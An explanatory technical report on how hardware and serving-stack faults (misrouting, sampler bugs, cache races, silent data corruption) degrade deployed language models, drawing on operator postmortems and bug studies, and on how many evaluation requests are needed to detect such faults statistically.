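# Whether API-level evaluations detect hardware and serving-stack faults in deployed AI systems

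## How a served model turns a request into text, and where faults enter

A large language model (LLM) offered as a commercial service runs on the provider's machines. Customers' programs send it prompts over the network through an application programming interface (API) and receive text in return. Customers, auditors and often the providers themselves test the model the same way, by sending prompts and scoring the replies against known answers or earlier replies. An *API-level evaluation* is a test that judges a served model only by what its API returns.

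The *serving stack*, the software between the request and the chip, routes the request, groups it with others, runs the model's arithmetic and picks each word of the reply. It runs on *accelerators*, chips such as GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A bug in the stack or a defect in a chip can spoil the answers even when the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are exactly as the developer released them. API-level evaluations may not reveal such faults. Anthropic admits in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that its evaluations did not capture the degradation that users of its Claude models were reporting.

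### The path of one request

*Inside vLLM* (Gordic) traces a request through vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine, as the code stood in August 2025. Commercial stacks differ in their details, but most engines share the main stages. Two studies of public bug reports, *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), give examples of real faults at many of these stages.

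When an API server receives the prompt "The capital of France is", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. It also attaches a request ID and the customer's settings. An error here gives the model a slightly different prompt from the one the customer wrote. Gu and colleagues diagnosed one case in which vLLM left out the start-of-text marker for Google's Gemma 3, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell.

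The router then chooses a *replica*, one running copy of the model. A busy *endpoint* (one model offered by one provider at one API address) may have many replicas. vLLM multiplies the number of requests waiting at each replica by four, adds the number already running there, and picks the replica with the lowest total. The customer cannot choose the replica. Replicas can also have different configurations, and a router can pick the wrong kind. Anthropic, for example, found that some short requests had gone to servers configured for very long prompts.

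Large models do not fit on one chip, so a replica is often a group of accelerators. Each chip may hold a slice of every layer (tensor parallelism), or successive layers may sit on different chips (pipeline parallelism). In both cases, the engine has to load the right weights onto each chip. SGLang, another open-source engine, once failed to load the output layer's weights onto the second stage of a two-stage pipeline, and Qwen3.5-4B returned incorrect results. Hardware faults can also enter here, because one defective chip can corrupt the whole group's output.

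Inside the replica, a scheduler decides which requests run in the next step. Accelerators are most efficient when they process many requests at once, so the engine joins the requests into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks so that each request attends only to its own tokens. After every step, finished requests leave the batch and new ones join. One request's state can leak into another. Liu and colleagues cite a bug in the engine llama.cpp in which workers shared a variable used by one of its sampling methods, so their states conflicted.

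The model's arithmetic has two phases. In *prefill*, the engine runs the whole prompt through the model in one pass and produces the first new token. In *decode*, it runs one pass for each further token, feeding in only the newest token. Another Gemma 3 fault occurred at this stage. Some of the model's layers should attend only to a window of recent tokens, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. Accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark dropped by nearly 30% with no error or warning, and the developers spent months on wrong diagnoses.

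Decode does not have to recompute earlier tokens because the engine keeps their intermediate results, known as keys and values, in the *key-value cache*. vLLM stores them in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks. If another prompt begins with the same text, the engine can reuse the full blocks. At one time, llama.cpp performed an incorrect shift operation within this cache. The engine uses the cached results to compute later tokens, so an error there can affect the rest of the reply and, where requests share blocks, other customers' replies.

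Each pass ends with *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. vLLM once split the final scoring layer of a Qwen 3 model wrongly across chips, which reduced accuracy. Two filters usually follow. Top-k keeps the k highest-scoring tokens; top-p keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose five candidates have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Top-k with k = 3 keeps the first three, and top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first two. Anthropic traced one of its incidents to a compiler bug that could make the filtering step drop the most probable token. In the example, with no other filter applied, the second candidate would then be chosen two times in three instead of one in five.

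Finally, the sampler draws a token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes the method that vLLM and most modern engines use. The engine takes the logit ℓᵢ of each surviving token, adds a random number zᵢ scaled by the temperature T, and picks the token with the largest sum ℓᵢ + T·zᵢ. At temperature zero the random term vanishes, so the engine always picks the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures the random numbers come from a seed, so the same seed and the same logits give the same token. Faults can occur in this step too. vLLM once failed to synchronize random-number generator state across pipeline workers.

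The new token joins the sequence and the loop repeats until the model emits a stop token or the reply reaches its length limit. The engine turns the tokens back into text, and the server adds the reason generation stopped, the number of tokens used and, on request, the tokens' probabilities. This last step can fail too. Liu and colleagues list a bug in which vLLM did not return the probabilities a user had requested.

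### Number formats and the order of addition

All of this arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a *mantissa* (the significant digits) and an *exponent* (the scale). The 32-bit format fp32 uses 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa. The 16-bit format fp16 uses 5 and 10, while bf16, also 16-bit, uses 8 and 7, which gives it the range of fp32 with far fewer significant digits. The common fp8 formats use 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, or 5 and 2. *Quantization* means storing or computing a model's numbers in a smaller format to save memory and time.

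Limited digits force rounding, and rounding makes the order of a sum matter. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a two-line example:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost because it is too small relative to 10²⁰. A model's forward pass adds up long lists of numbers, and the kernels (the small programs that do this on the chip) may add them in a different order when the batch size changes. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times, even though nothing is broken.

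A serving stack can also use too little numerical precision. vLLM kept a running total in bf16 for one embedding model, and rounding errors accumulated until the results no longer matched the reference version. Gu and colleagues attribute 19.4% of the silent errors they studied to numerical precision alone, with no mistake in the program's logic. These errors make testing harder because a tester has to distinguish harmful rounding errors from the harmless ones that every healthy system produces.

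### Loud faults and silent faults

Loud faults make the server crash, return an error code or become very slow. A NaN ("not a number", the value for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero) is also loud if software checks for it. Ordinary operational monitoring catches most loud faults. A silent fault leaves the service running and the reply well formed, but the text is wrong or worse than it should be.

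Liu and colleagues give the best available count of the two kinds. They labelled 929 bugs in five inference engines, from reports filed up to December 2024. Of the 664 that occurred during inference or serving, 393 crashed or hung the engine and 121 produced unexpected output. They examined 102 cases with wrong output tokens more closely. The text was garbled in 37, meaningless in 20, of abnormal length in 15 and repetitive in 13. Somebody could have noticed most of these from a single reply. The remaining 17 were inconsistencies that could be found by comparing outputs between settings or engines.

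These numbers probably overstate how easy faults are to detect, because they come from bugs that users noticed and reported. A fault that lowers accuracy by two points may never be reported. Gu and colleagues searched the vLLM and SGLang trackers specifically for silent errors. Among the 70 resolved cases, the most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored lower on benchmarks. For instance, a model affected by the Gemma 3 window bug was asked to add up a food order. It priced the sandwiches, chips and cookies correctly at $15, $3 and $2, but then wrote "15 + 15 + 15 = 45" and gave a total of $100 instead of $29. A reader who saw only that reply would likely blame the model rather than the software serving it.

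A fault that produces an explicit error in one layer can also show no visible error in the layers above it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of incidents in one LLM agent system, describes a logging bug that saved an HTTP error page in place of news items. The model processed the error text and wrote a confident industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which went to the user as a routine digest. The paper calls this *fail-plausible*. This fault was in the application around the model, not in a serving stack, but a test of the final text would face the same difficulty.

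### Kinds of hardware fault

Chips fail in ways that software does not, and *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) sorts these faults by how long they last. Its experiments concern training, but the physical mechanisms are the same when a chip serves requests.

A *transient* fault happens once, as when a particle strike flips a bit, and the next computation is fine. A *permanent* fault comes from a manufacturing defect or wear, and in the simplest case one point in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1. An *intermittent* fault also has a lasting physical cause, often a signal path that has become slightly too slow, but it appears only at certain voltages, temperatures or workloads. Usage of these terms varies. For example, Meta (2025), in an account of its own data centres, classes load-dependent errors as "transient".

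Any of these can cause *silent data corruption* (SDC), a wrong result that the hardware computes without any error signal. Data-centre chips have protection, notably error-correcting codes, which add check bits to stored data. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes SDC as corruption that gets past such mechanisms, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) points to faults in logic that lacks protection. The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. Tyagi and colleagues give the example of a flipped exponent bit that turns 3.141 into 3248, whereas a flip in the mantissa reduces precision only slightly. Some faults are *masked*, meaning they leave the output unchanged.

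Whether an API test detects a fault depends heavily on how persistent the fault is. A transient fault corrupts one reply, and repeating the request gives an unaffected one. A permanent fault recurs, but only for requests that reach the affected replica. If one of a hundred equally busy replicas is bad, about 99 in 100 test prompts never reach it. An intermittent fault may not appear in a test run at a quiet hour, when the chips are cool.

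### What the API returns and what it leaves out

API-level tests use the text that an endpoint returns. Some endpoints also return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the chosen tokens and sometimes to a few alternatives.

Log-probabilities can reveal faults that are hard to detect from the text alone. Suppose a fault lowers the leading token's probability from 0.70 to 0.60 and raises the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.30. At temperature zero, the text does not change, because the same token still leads. At temperature one, the fault changes one draw in ten, so a tester needs many draws to establish the change. The leading token's log-probability falls from −0.36 to −0.51, which a single request can show if ordinary rounding noise is much smaller. However, if an engine records log-probabilities from the model's forward pass before the filters run, a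 fault in the filters or the sampler can leave them unchanged.

Neither kind of evidence tells the tester:

- which replica answered, and so which chips did the work;
- which build of the engine, compiler and kernels was running;
- which precision the provider used for the weights, the arithmetic and the cache;
- which other requests shared the batch.

A reply can change with the model and its weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. Karvonen and colleagues say a verifier must hold all of these fixed to check a reply. A customer controls the sampling settings and, at best, the seed, and the rest can vary from one request to the next. Anthropic serves Claude on Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. If a tester sends the same prompt twice and gets different answers, they cannot tell from the text whether the hardware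 or the batch differed or the sampler drew another token.

### Changed, worse, and why

It helps to keep three questions apart: has the output changed, is it worse, and what caused it?

To show that the output has changed, a tester needs to compare it with earlier outputs or with those of a *reference implementation*, a copy of the model that the tester trusts to run correctly. The tester doesn't have to judge quality, but the comparison also picks up harmless changes and repairs. For example, when Anthropic replaced its faulty top-k code with an exact version, it warned that the choice of tokens near the top-p cutoff might differ slightly.

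It is harder to tell whether the output is worse, because that requires a standard of quality. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test of correctness exists for silent bugs even in the libraries beneath a model, since the right result depends on the operation and its inputs. Free text is surely no easier to judge. Benchmarks supply a standard for the tasks they contain, but they can miss a fault that mainly affects long conversations or rare languages. According to Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), whose *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* reviews 94 sources, the importance of a detectable change shows in the application that uses the output, through measures such as task success.

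The cause of a fault is the hardest thing to determine from outside the system. Gu and colleagues describe two bugs that had nearly the same symptom, lower benchmark accuracy for Gemma 3 on vLLM. One came from the attention window deep inside the model and the other from a missing marker at the start of the prompt. Similar bugs can also have different symptoms. A wrong window size for Gemma 3 in SGLang produced obvious garbage, while vLLM's window bug produced fluent mistakes. Gu and colleagues conclude that outputs alone reveal little about the cause, and their tool compares the model's internal values, component by component, with those of a reference implementation. They consider even this tool poorly suited to concurrency bugs and hardware corruption, which may leave no stable difference to trace.

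## What operators found when their served models went wrong

Operators can inspect the router, compiler and chips beneath the API. When an operator publishes an account of an incident, outsiders can see which faults its tests missed. Anthropic's postmortem of 17 September 2025 is unusually detailed, and the company says it does not normally share this much about its infrastructure.

### Three faults in Claude

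In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had worsened. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. The complaints grew more frequent, and in late August Anthropic opened an investigation that uncovered three separate faults.

| Fault | Models | Start | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, with rollout continuing to 18 September |
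| Output corruption on TPU servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus models), 2 September (Sonnet 4) |
| Wrong results from approximate top-k on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The public learned of the faults piecemeal. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice in which Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack for 56.5 hours of lower quality on Opus 4.1. The dates match the output corruption. On 9 September, Anthropic's incident log entry *Model output quality* (2025) described two more faults, with dates that fit the misrouting and the top-k bug. Anthropic announced on 12 September, 38 days after the misrouting began, that it had identified the root causes. The log listed the misrouting as resolved on 9 September, but the corrected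 routing did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

The misrouting began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router started sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that the company was preparing for prompts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the rules that spread requests over servers, sent many more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers.

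About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many. If the router misdirected 1% of requests independently, a user who sent 36 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other. Sticky routing also weakens a test, because twenty follow-up questions in one conversation may all reach the same server.

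The misrouting rate depended even more on the platform. On Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud services that offer Claude, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, so a tester there would have needed more than 250,000 requests, on average, to encounter one that was misrouted. Customers of Anthropic's own API could not have learned anything about the misrouting on 31 August from a perfect score on Vertex AI.

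The output corruption was easier to see. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare in their context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This test should catch stray Thai characters but would miss a wrong digit or variable name.

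The top-k bug, which made the sampler drop the most likely token, is a separate fault from the corruption, which gave an unlikely token too much probability. They are easy to confuse because both appeared on TPUs within about a day of each other and both put wrong tokens into replies.

### How a fix exposed the top-k bug

To choose a token, the sampler has to find the most probable candidates. Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more, so the chips have to sort the probabilities together.

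Claude's models compute next-token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32. A setting that is on by default lets XLA, the compiler that turns the model's code into TPU instructions, convert some operations to fp32 to save time. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable therefore ran at different precisions and sometimes identified different ones. The most probable token could then drop out of consideration.

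Suppose, for example, that the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012. Near that value, bf16 numbers are about 0.002 apart, so the probability rounds to 0.4004. If one operation computes the highest probability as 0.4012, and another keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high, the most likely token is discarded.

Anthropic first noticed the symptom in December 2024, when its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Engineers added a workaround for that case. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the compiler setting, and on 26 August they deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision mismatch. They then removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause.

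That workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. For speed, the sampler used an approximate top-k operation, which can get the least probable tokens wrong with little effect on quality. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

The bug was hard to pin down. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the code gave correct results on CPUs. API customers could not have recreated the conditions on purpose because they cannot set the batch size.

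Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there. It later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug and rolled that model back too. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change as a precaution. It also switched to exact top-k, which had become efficient enough to use, and moved some more operations to fp32.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

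Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also make spot checks and try each deployment first on a *canary*, a small group of servers or requests.

The company says its evaluations failed because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad token may not change the final answer. The size of the faults also made them harder to detect. A fault that touches 0.8% of requests can lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, even if it ruins every answer it touches. A benchmark needs a great many questions to distinguish such a drop from chance, and a few spot checks would almost certainly miss it.

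Anthropic does not say specifically why the canaries missed the faults. A canary reveals a fault only if the tests run on it are sensitive enough, and the same noisy evaluations would have been no more sensitive there. Conditions on the canaries may also have differed from those in full production. The top-k bug occurred only at certain batch sizes, and the misrouting became serious only after a load-balancing change that engineers had no reason to treat as a change to the model. As one remedy, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems" to catch errors like the misrouting, which an evaluation that bypasses the production router cannot detect.

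User complaints, not evaluations, prompted the investigation, and specific examples helped engineers isolate the bugs. But engineers cannot tell from a complaint which server, build or chip was involved. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so together the complaints looked like random degradation. When complaints spiked on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

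Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the work further by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The rules protect customers, but they kept engineers from seeing conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic promised continuous tests in production and better tools for debugging user feedback without compromising privacy. It says it has developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It has not published their detection rates, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would catch another fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

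### Complaints with a cause outside the serving stack

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude again. Nolan (2026) covered the complaints on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the company's products, mainly Claude Code. The company said the API and the inference layer were unaffected.

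On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long for answers that the interface seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence on most tasks at medium effort. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic engineers tried to make it cheaper to resume Claude Code sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well. Claude continued with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

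On 16 April, Anthropic instructed Claude to keep its replies short. It put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that the product sends with each user's request. The instruction made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

According to Anthropic, the model and the serving stack were working normally, so an evaluation that sent its own prompts straight to the API would have correctly found no fault. Claude Code was sending different requests, with a lower effort setting, missing reasoning or an extra instruction. The two episodes looked much alike to users. In both, changes that affected different people at different times together seemed like a general, inconsistent decline.

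Tests of the product also missed the faults at first. The reasoning bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The instruction to keep replies short had also passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. So an evaluation could detect the problem once engineers knew roughly where to look and compared versions of the prompt that differed by a single line.

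Anthropic says it could "immediately confirm" that the API and inference layer were sound, but it does not say how. The 2025 faults in those same layers took weeks to find, so it would be useful to know the method. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* also attributes the claim only to Anthropic.

Complaints are weak evidence of a fault. The Decoder reports that in 2023 many users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", which OpenAI denied, and Willison says such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Investigating every wave of complaints as a hardware fault would waste a lot of an operator's time, although an operator that dismissed them all would have missed the bugs of August 2025.

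### OpenAI's tests of each type of hardware

OpenAI received many similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, around the launch of the model gpt-5-codex in September 2025. Neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the resulting investigation, which found several small problems but no single large one.

The team changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. It also ran separate evaluations on each type of hardware and found "slight performance issues" on some older machines. As a cross-check, the team trained statistical models to relate the hourly rate at which users returned to the hardware, server cluster, software version and other features of their requests. The models gave the finding some support, and OpenAI removed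 the older hardware from its fleet.

Ordinary evaluations detected a difference associated with hardware here because the team chose which machines would answer. The normal router would have mixed in replies from newer machines and diluted the difference. The evidence is thin, because Tibo gives no scores and does not say whether the older chips were defective, ran different kernels or used different number formats. The finding concerns a type of hardware and does not establish that any chip was computing wrong results.

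Codex also had a bug in *constrained sampling*, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model was trained on, and some replies switched language mid-sentence. In one example, an English explanation of code ends in Korean. OpenAI believes the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's TPU corruption caused almost the same symptom through a quite different fault.

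Engineers also compared the raw tokens that reached the inference engine under versions of OpenAI's API software going back months. They found two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools and concluded that these did no harm. The exact comparison revealed a change so small that a benchmark would probably have missed it, but engineers had to work out separately whether it mattered.

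Other problems were in the product. For instance, when a conversation grows too long, Codex has the model summarize it and start afresh, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary. The team had also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn optional code on or off, to reduce the number of configurations that could be at fault.

### Faults that need heavy load

People who used GLM-5 for complex coding tasks reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters, but its Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, could not reproduce these errors in its standard test environment. Engineers reproduced them only after they simulated production traffic, adjusted the balance between prefill and decode machines, and raised the load. Even then, the errors appeared in only 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. TraeAI's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates the company's technical post to 30 April 2026,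 and openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarizes it in English.

The main cause was a race, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. Zhipu runs prefill and decode on separate machines, and the prefill side writes keys and values over the network into the decode side's cache. When a request ended early, the decode side could release its part of the cache for reuse while an old write was still on its way. The late write could then land in memory already assigned to another request. Zhipu's fix makes the decode side wait to release the memory until the prefill side confirms that no write is outstanding. Engineers also fixed a second race, in which computation could start before cached data had finished loading. TraeAI's digest of an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI gives the same symptoms and causes.

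Zhipu found a warning signal in *speculative decoding*, which speeds up generation by having a fast component draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check and accept or reject. When the main model accepted unusually few tokens, the cache was often wrong and the text garbled. When it accepted nearly all of them, the text was usually repetitive. Zhipu now stops a reply if the acceptance rate exceeds 0.96, or if the accepted length falls below 1.4 tokens once the reply is longer than 128 tokens. The engine already produces these numbers, but customers who see only the text do not get them.

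How often the fault occurred in service is uncertain. According to openclaweco, the main fix reduced anomalies from over 0.001% of requests to below 0.0003%. The rate of 3 to 5 in 10,000 is higher, at 0.03% to 0.05%. This may be because the reproduction used a deliberately heavy load, but the summary does not explain the difference.

Cloudflare, which serves GLM and Moonshot's Kimi models, guards against a related failure. Its *Smaller, faster, safer* explains that hundreds of requests share one cache, so the cache's bookkeeping has to be exactly right. Each page of the cache carries a tag that changes whenever the engine reassigns the page. Before a supported decode operation reads from the cache, the server checks that the tags match those it recorded for that request, and it aborts the request if they do not. Cloudflare measured a throughput reduction of less than 1% from this protection.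 The company reports no incident. It argues that at its volume even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly, and no realistic API-level evaluation sends enough requests to find a fault that rare.

### Bug reports from open-source engines

Commercial operators publish few incident reports, but the public bug trackers of open-source engines provide a much larger sample. Liu and colleagues assigned 1,053 root causes to their 929 bugs, since some bugs had more than one. The largest group, 41%, was faulty functionality, meaning code that did the wrong thing. Another 29% came from the environment, such as an incompatible chip backend or library version, and 23% came from configuration.

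Crashes had many different causes, but 88 of the 145 causes of wrong outputs were faulty functionality. In one case, vLLM had an error in its implementation of rotary position embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text. Somebody reported the error after a comparison showed that vLLM's output differed from the original model's. In another case, a model generated incorrect tokens after somebody converted it for Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM in an 8-bit integer format while the engine ran in bf16.

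Serving engines often have to convert a model's files into their own format, which can introduce faults before the first request arrives. Liu and colleagues found eight bugs in which the converter gave no warning and produced files that looked complete but were wrong. For example, llama.cpp converted a broken model file without a warning. A fault like this would affect every replica that loads the file, so it should be easier for an API-level evaluation to detect than one bad chip among many, provided that the tester has a correct copy for comparison.

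The mix of symptoms was very similar across the five engines, with correlations above 0.9. Liu and colleagues used their results to test llama.cpp. They automatically generated combinations of settings and watched for crashes and the kinds of wrong output they had catalogued. They found two bugs that llama.cpp's developers confirmed and fixed, including one that made replies the wrong length. The method requires control over the engine's settings, which customers of a commercial API mostly lack.

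*Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites another analysis, of bugs in vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, in which misuse of programming interfaces between software components was the leading cause, at about 40%. That category accounts for only 7% of causes in Liu and colleagues' data. The two analyses cover different software and may define their categories differently, so the leading cause is not settled. Most of the bugs in the vLLM and Transformers analysis had escaped the projects' existing tests, often because the test cases were inadequate, even though developers can test any part of their own code directly.

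### Faults that nobody reports

More visible faults are more likely to be documented. Dubey's *Seer fixes Seer* describes a highly visible one at Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software. Sentry's debugging agent used a Gemini model through Google Cloud and temporarily avoided any region that returned too many errors. It should never have avoided the European region where Sentry had reserved capacity, but developers had written that exception only for the American deployment. The omission did no visible harm for months. Then, on 21 February 2026, an outage at Google triggered the fault. With 80–90% of requests to one service failing and more than 40,000 errors coming in, nobody needed an evaluation to notice the problem.

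Silent faults raise no such alarm, so fewer of them reach bug trackers. Liu and colleagues classed only about 1% of symptoms as silent errors, but their sample consisted of reported bugs, so that figure is a poor guide to how common such errors are.

Even a dedicated investigation can miss a problem. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer's account by johnzfitch, describes a regression outside the serving stack, in the Codex command-line program that runs on the user's own computer. The first affected version, 0.43.0, came out on 1 October 2025. OpenAI's investigators evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards and published their findings on 31 October without identifying the regression. The developer reported it, with a reproduction and benchmarks, on 8 January 2026.

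Outsiders also cannot check the operators' accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to publish and made their own estimates of the share affected. A company has some interest in describing a fault as small and already fixed. Admissions that hurt the company, such as Anthropic's statement that its evaluations failed, are probably the most reliable parts.

None of these operators reports finding a defective chip behind the bad answers. That is weak evidence that defective chips are rare, because an operator must trace a complaint to a machine before it can suspect the machine. OpenAI did not upgrade its feedback tool to trace complaints this way until the October 2025 investigation.

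## How many requests a test needs to notice a fault

Anthropic said its evaluations failed to reveal the faults of August 2025 because of noise. Whether a test can detect a fault depends on how many requests the fault affects, how badly it degrades the replies and how the tester analyses them. A simple statistical model quantifies these effects.

### The faulty service as a mixture

Let P stand for the replies that a correct service gives, R for the replies it gives under the fault, and f for the affected share, the fraction of requests that the fault touches. A tester who cannot tell which requests are affected receives replies from the mixture

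Q = (1 − f)P + fR

The same problem arises in other fields. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, give the example of disease surveillance, where doctors want to discover an outbreak while few people are infected.

A benchmark scores each reply as right or wrong. If a fault affects a fraction f of requests and lowers accuracy on them by d, the benchmark score falls by f × d. Suppose that a healthy model answers 80% of the questions correctly, that the tester knows this figure exactly, and that accuracy on affected requests is 60%, so d is 20 percentage points. Both accuracies are assumptions for illustration. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting deviations in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fault (80% *power*).

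NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers this kind of test, which compares a proportion with a known value. With p₀ for the healthy accuracy and p₁ for the accuracy of the faulty service as a whole, the standard formula for the number of questions is

n = [ (1.960·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.8416·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where 1.960 and 0.8416 are the normal-distribution values for a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. At f = 0.8%, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted at first, p₁ is 79.84% and the tester needs about 490,000 questions. At f = 16%, the share in the worst hour, p₁ is 76.8% and about 1,270 questions are enough. If the fault touches every request, 36 will do.

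Few benchmarks come close to the size needed to detect the 0.16-point gap in the first case. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that even a two-point gap between models is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on the assumed damage. At f = 0.8%, the tester would need 31,000 questions if the fault ruined every answer it touched, but 7.9 million if accuracy on affected requests fell only to 75%. The number grows roughly with 1/(f·d)², so halving either the affected share f or the damage d roughly quadruples it. If the tester has to measure the healthy accuracy with a separate run of independent questions, each of the two runs needs about 980,000.

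### Comparing runs question by question

A tester can get more information from the same questions by keeping the score on each one. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare two runs of a model and count only the *flips*, the questions that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. If the model has not become worse, a flip is equally likely to favor either run.

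In one experiment, the Amazon team stored the key-value cache of Llama 3.1 8B in an 8-bit format and ran 25,282 questions. The score fell by 0.79 points. About 2,280 answers flipped, roughly 1,240 from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. A split that uneven would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 runs. Treating the two scores as independent would have overstated the uncertainty in the drop by a factor of about two.

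The number of questions this method needs depends on how often scores flip between runs. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% flipped when they reran the same command, and up to 2.8% when they changed the hardware, the engine or the number of chips. At those rates, their power formula gives roughly 40,000 to 90,000 questions, compared with 490,000 in the example. But when they raised the temperature to 0.3, about 20% of scores on one benchmark flipped from run to run, and at that rate the method would need about 610,000 questions.

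They say their tests can confidently attribute a drop of 0.3 points to real degradation. The claim is based on a run of Llama 3.3 70B with 20,282 questions, in which two of their three tests flagged the drop at the 5% level. Their formula implies that the main test would detect a true drop of that size about 65% of the time. The method is a clear improvement on comparing averages, but a suite of that size would usually miss a drop of 0.16 points.

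The tester can also drop questions that are unlikely to reveal a fault. Kübler and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B each of the 12,032 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark ten times and found 5,604 whose scores never changed. Removing these nearly halved the number of questions, and the remaining ones still included 86% of the score changes caused by one kind of quantization and 89% of those caused by another.

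A test can also send more requests by repeating its questions, but this helps less than adding new ones if the questions are a sample from a larger set. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers to each question instead of one lowered the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2% to 7.5%. Ten times as many independent questions would have lowered it to about 4.2%, because they also reduce the noise from the choice of questions. A tester looking for a fault can avoid much of that noise by keeping the questions fixed.

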